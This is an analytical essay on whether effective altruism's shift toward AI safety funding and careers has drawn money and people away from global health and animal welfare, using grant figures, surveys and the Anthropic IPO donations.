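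About $100 million of this came from Coefficient Giving, which gave roughly a tenth of its money to animals in both years. Other donors gave about $50 million, up from just over $10 million. A single funder therefore provides more than half of the money for animals, and moving some of that money to AI could hurt them more than it would hurt GiveWell's charities. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, wrote in 2023 that some of its best grants for farm animals would often go unfunded without it, while other donors would cover GiveWell's best opportunities.

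### Would global health have received more without longtermism?

Rising spending totals can't show whether AI funding has displaced global health funding. In Vox, Piper doubted that longtermism had slowed the movement down. She thought MacAskill's book was introducing many people to effective altruism, including its work on present problems.

The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who disputed this asked for evidence that longtermism brings in people who then give to other causes. Another commenter in the same discussion of the Vox article suggested that the causes hardly compete, since most of the money goes to present causes and most of the careers go to future ones. Present causes no longer receive most of the money at Coefficient Giving. The causes can also compete for people, because someone who goes into AI safety might otherwise have worked on malaria.

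The growth that reassured Piper soon stopped. Open Philanthropy had committed $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022. In October 2023 it committed $300 million for the next three years, or $100 million a year. GiveWell (2023) warned that it would need strong growth in other donations to make up the difference. GiveWell had projected $421 million from other donors for 2024, but it raised $307 million, according to Coefficient Giving. Other donors gave $52 million more than in 2023, according to *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024, driven overwhelmingly by returning donors*, but Open Philanthropy's support had fallen by $250 million a year.

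Open Philanthropy's explanation is the best direct evidence of crowding out. Its available assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. This fall, events in the world, and "growth in our giving opportunities" to combat catastrophic risks led it to reconsider how it divided its money. It planned to spend less on health and wellbeing than it had expected. It had also found better uses for the money within health and wellbeing, such as work on air quality in South Asia.

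A cut in proportion to the fall in assets would have left GiveWell with about $233 million a year. The drop to $100 million doesn't show that the other $133 million went to AI. Open Philanthropy had raised the minimum standard for its health and wellbeing grants by roughly three-quarters since July 2022. The last grants its money would fund at GiveWell tended to be close to that standard, so the rise affected them more than most of its other health work. Some of the money went to other health programmes, and Open Philanthropy didn't say how much of the cut came from its decision to favour catastrophic risks.

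The trade-off remains even though growth has returned. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", although nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026. In early 2025 the team that funds effective giving listed the movement's growing focus on catastrophic risks among the difficulties facing that work, writing that it was creating challenges for health and wellbeing projects.

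Good Ventures' long-term plans make some crowding out hard to avoid. In 2023 Open Philanthropy said its main funders intended to spend virtually all of their assets within their lifetimes. If they do, each dollar they spend on AI safety is one they will never spend on something else, unless the AI work brings in more money. Open Philanthropy also began as a project of GiveWell, which makes it less likely that its funders needed longtermism to interest them in global health. Without longtermism, they would probably have given more of their fortune to present causes, though not necessarily to malaria nets.

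The growth of both causes since 2024 is weak evidence against this, because the growth has other explanations. Good Ventures' available assets rose by about half between the end of 2023 and late 2025, so it could give more to everything. Cuts to American foreign aid may have prompted some of GiveWell's donors to give more in 2025, though Moore isn't sure how much the cuts mattered. Longtermism could still have helped global health by attracting new donors. In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million. If donors who came to it because of AI also paid for health programmes, that would support Piper's argument.

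Better data could narrow the disagreement. Coefficient Giving could publish how much it had planned, before its 2023 review, to spend on global health, and how much it would have spent if nothing but its assets had changed. Giving What We Can could ask its members whether longtermism influenced their pledge. Animal Charity Evaluators already asks donors where their money would otherwise have gone, and 43% named other organisations aligned with effective altruism. People who fund AI safety could be asked the same question. The most useful evidence would be the giving histories of individual donors, which would show whether people who start giving to AI safety then give less to GiveWell.

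## Does influence count for more than dollar totals?

Critics can accept every figure about bed nets and still argue that budgets are the wrong measure. The work effective altruists recommend to recruits, and the companies and governments those recruits join, may matter more than how donors divide their money. By that measure, the movement is more focused on AI than it appears from its grants.

The argument works because a dollar buys different things in different causes. Protecting more children from malaria means buying more nets, so the cost rises with the number of children. A fellowship costs little by comparison, and a former fellow may go on to shape a company's safety policy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people for careers in AI safety. By GiveWell's figures, the same sum would buy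 about 42,000 nets and save about 45 lives. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and it told Coefficient Giving that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at the biggest AI companies and in government institutes. But MATS has needed much more money since 2019, and Berger chose it as a success story, so its results are a poor guide to those of the average small grant.

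Small grants have also bought influence for present causes. Berger's other examples are the campaign to legalise more housing in American cities, which his organisation was the first to fund on any scale, and the organisation's work on farm animals. Coefficient Giving projects that the animal reforms will improve another 10 billion lives over the next ten years if they stay in place. Olvera adds that effective altruists made cash a standard of comparison in foreign aid, and that the American aid agency USAID began testing some of its programmes against giving poor people money. Critics therefore need to show not only that small grants can buy influence, but also that the movement uses more of its influence on AI or that its influence there does harm.

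### Careers, conferences and members

The clearest evidence for the critics is 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). 80,000 Hours gives career advice based on effective altruism, and it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. It announced that it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and acknowledged that this would leave those areas "more neglected". It kept its old articles online and pointed to other organisations, such as Animal Advocacy Careers. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, the head of its advising team wrote that the team would still talk to people interested in animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants who weren't mainly interested in AI.

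The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and its online forum, has resisted choosing a cause. Zach, its chief executive, wrote in August 2024 that it would promote principles above any single cause. But he also expected AI safety to go on getting the most attention, and he published a breakdown of the main-stage sessions at its 2023 EA Global conferences. About a third covered general topics such as career skills. The first row of this table shows how the rest were divided:

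| What is divided | Catastrophic or long-term risks | Global health, or people alive now | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific conference sessions, 2023 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Resources, as members would like to divide them, 2024 | 35% | 37% | 24% |
| The network's money, 2024 | 20% | 50% | 7% |
| The network's money, 2025 | 30% | 50% | 10% |

The categories don't match exactly, but the conferences favoured existential risk far more than either the donors or the members did. Zach explained this partly by the centre's funding, most of which came from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risks team. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animals. He also worried about an echo chamber, in which the centre cites a survey of the movement's leaders to justify focusing on existential risk, then invites more people who work on it to the next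 leaders' meeting.

*Building sustainable momentum*, by Zach and Oscar, reports that the centre's operations cost $21.8 million in 2025. That is about 1% of what the whole network gave away, so a funder can affect what members hear about with a sum that is small compared with total grants. However, not all of the centre's influence favours AI. Its Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, while its fund for the long-term future was in maintenance mode without a full-time chair.

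*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports members' preferences from a survey of about 1,850 people. AI and global health tied for first, with about 70% of respondents calling each a top or near-top priority. People who described themselves as highly engaged wanted 39% of resources to go to longtermist causes and 30% to people alive now, while the less engaged wanted 30% for longtermist causes and 46% for people alive now. If the highly engaged also run the organisations, the movement's leaders probably care more about AI than its members do. But even the highly engaged would give over half of the resources to people and animals alive now.

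An older survey comes closest to showing that people moved from one cause to the other. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of the effective altruists surveyed had changed their main cause since joining, and that 57% of those, or nearly a quarter of all respondents, had moved away from global poverty. Most of those who changed cause had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks. The survey didn't establish whether people who left global poverty would have kept working or donating for the poor if they had never met longtermists, and many may have changed their opinions without changing their jobs.

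Olvera replies that the loud minority who expect AI to kill everyone don't speak for most people in AI safety, let alone for the movement. She may well be right about them, but the survey suggests that giving AI a high priority is a majority view.

### Do the AI safety grants stay within the movement?

In Jacobin, Davis argues that effective altruism has become a way for a privileged subculture around the technology industry to fund itself. He writes that AI safety lets funders "spread money around a self-selecting community" of researchers and activists through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. The movement is close-knit. Berger mentions in a footnote that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025, six years after the first grant, and that several of his longest-serving AI strategists left Coefficient Giving that year. He considers it a good sign that such people can work at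 research organisations such as METR and Forethought, some of which Coefficient Giving funds.

Paying specialists isn't self-dealing in itself, because any funder of research pays researchers, and the intended beneficiaries are mostly other people. Olvera also says that AI safety now recruits through its own training programmes, and that many newcomers care about AI but have little interest in effective altruism. If so, Davis's "self-selecting community" consists less and less of effective altruists. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025, worth $157 million. Counting how many recipients already belonged to the movement would test Davis's charge better than the total does.

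He also thinks AI safety is no longer a sensible cause by effective altruists' own standards. He argues that it isn't economically neglected, citing Anthropic's valuation of around $1.5 trillion. But that valuation reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn, and a highly valued company can still spend too little on safety. His doubt that anyone knows how to make AI safe is harder to answer. Berger thinks better models had made experimental safety research more tractable by early 2025, but that is well short of a solution.

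The claim that the money only circulates among friends is in some tension with the claim that it buys power, though both could be true if the friends have influence elsewhere. In a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found a tight network that relied heavily on trust and reputation, and mentioned that a relatively small group had outsized influence on policy. An ethnography can show how such a network operates, but not which policies would have been different without the network.

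### Anthropic and the new donors

In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its public offering will bring the movement billions of dollars. The article is mostly about what Torres thinks effective altruists do with money and status. Its examples include their promotion of Bankman-Fried and a publicity budget of up to $10 million for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a figure Torres attributes to a whistleblower at a public relations firm. If that figure is right, the book's backers were ready to spend an amount on publicising longtermism that would save about 1,800 lives if spent on malaria nets.

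The offering took place on 18 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports an estimate that Anthropic and its employees had committed stock worth about $156 billion to charity, at a share price of $95. About half of it is in a fund that Anthropic owns, and the rest is employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts. If effective altruist charities received just 1.3% of that sum, they would get as much as the whole network gave in 2025. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. That pledge isn't legally binding, and they haven't decided who will receive the money.

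Torres has good reasons to expect some of the money to reach the movement. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) traces the friendship of two founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, to a car journey they spent discussing which charities could do the most good. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Yet when Anthropic made a gift to Bay Area charities in November, the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and other local groups. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to a government savings scheme for children. Money that does reach effective altruists may also go to the poor. Singer calls the windfall a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty.

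Even gifts to malaria charities would tie the movement more closely to the AI industry. When the shares fell from about $95 to $87.64, the committed stock lost $12 billion in value, six times what the network gave in 2025. Regulation that slowed AI down could also lower the stock's value, so charities that will never work on AI now have a financial interest in how investors value AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should lead instead. But Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, reports a claim by David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, that companies like Anthropic talk about safety to bring in rules that would hurt their competitors.

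In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) objects to the wealth itself, arguing that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy" they wanted to build. Large donations don't refute this, since a billionaire who chooses which causes to fund still has great power. But it would be odd for people who wanted to hoard their money to choose a doctrine that tells them to give most of it away. The charge would be more convincing if the donors kept the money, as the Anthropic founders' pledge allows them to do.

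### Diverting attention and speeding up AI

Critics often conflate the claim that this influence diverts people from work on present harms with the claim that it helped to start or speed up the AI race. A programmer who leaves an advertising company for Anthropic takes nothing from malaria control but may help to build more powerful AI. A malaria researcher who leaves to campaign for a pause in AI development is no longer working on a present harm, but is trying to slow AI development.

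The best evidence of diversion comes from inside the movement, where staff time and conference slots are limited. Evidence about public attention points the other way. In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the result, notes that the experiment does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, partly because politicians kept acting on immediate problems. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar content. These findings concern present harms from AI and may not hold for causes such as malaria.

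Different evidence supports the claim about the race. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) says that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. Davis argues that much of this safety research, such as training models with human feedback, also made AI more capable. 80,000 Hours itself says that someone working at an AI company could do "a large amount of accidental harm".

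It is very uncertain how much faster AI has developed as a result. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, about 40 times what the effective altruist network gave away in 2025, so the movement's donations can hardly be sustaining the race now. Its people and early money could have mattered more when the field was small. Measuring that effect would require estimating how soon other companies would have built similar systems without them. The movement's political power is also clearly limited. When Amodei and other industry leaders warned about AI in September 2026, Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown, and his officials attacked effective altruism by name.

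### Is AI safety itself a present cause?

Many people who work on AI safety think they are protecting people already alive. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that companies will develop AGI within the next decade. If AI might kill everyone by 2040, safety research could protect the same children as malaria nets. Anyone who counts all AI safety work as neglect of the living is assuming that the danger is remote or that the work won't reduce it.

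A variation on the invented example of the donor with $10 million shows how much depends on that assumption. The health programme would save 2,000 lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, $10 million of AI research would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in four million to save as many lives on average. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone may find that easy to believe, because at that rate $1 billion of research would remove only one two-thousandth of the risk. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would have to believe that $40 million could remove the risk entirely.

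The survey of members gives mixed evidence about their motives. On average they were neutral about the statement that effects on the very long-term future matter most, but they were split into two camps. Agreement fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 while the priority they gave to AI rose, so longtermism is unlikely to explain the rise. But members who agreed with the statement also tended to rate AI more highly. Forlini also cites a poll in which 63% of Americans, few of whom can be longtermists, said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

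None of this would satisfy Gebru, because research on controlling future AI systems may not help the people AI has already harmed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks from AI, but admits that the two compete for resources. AI safety and AI ethics research have nonetheless grown apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes AI safety as "heavily influenced" by effective altruism and proposes ways to reunite the two fields.

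### How could anyone measure influence?

Researchers could measure some of this influence fairly well. MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, so it must reject many who are nearly as good as those it admits. Comparing the two groups' later careers would show how many people the programme moves into AI safety. Asking what they did before would show how many came from global health. The 80% figure for alumni has no such comparison group. A similar study could compare people who sought advice from 80,000 Hours before it changed its strategy with those who sought it afterwards.

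Rough estimates already exist for donations. Giving What We Can estimates that each of its 10% pledges leads to an extra $15,000 of high-impact giving over its lifetime. By that estimate, the pledges made at the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2025 conferences are worth about $2.6 million. The centre hasn't worked out how much of the credit it deserves, and it admits that it needs better ways to assess its overall cost-effectiveness.

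Influence on governments is the hardest kind to measure, because many groups press for the same law and officials rarely record who persuaded them. Anthropic's new donors will be easier to track. Many employees will be able to sell or give away most of their shares from spring 2027, and their choices will test Torres's prediction. The results may take time, since some of the stock will go into donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out anything in a given year.
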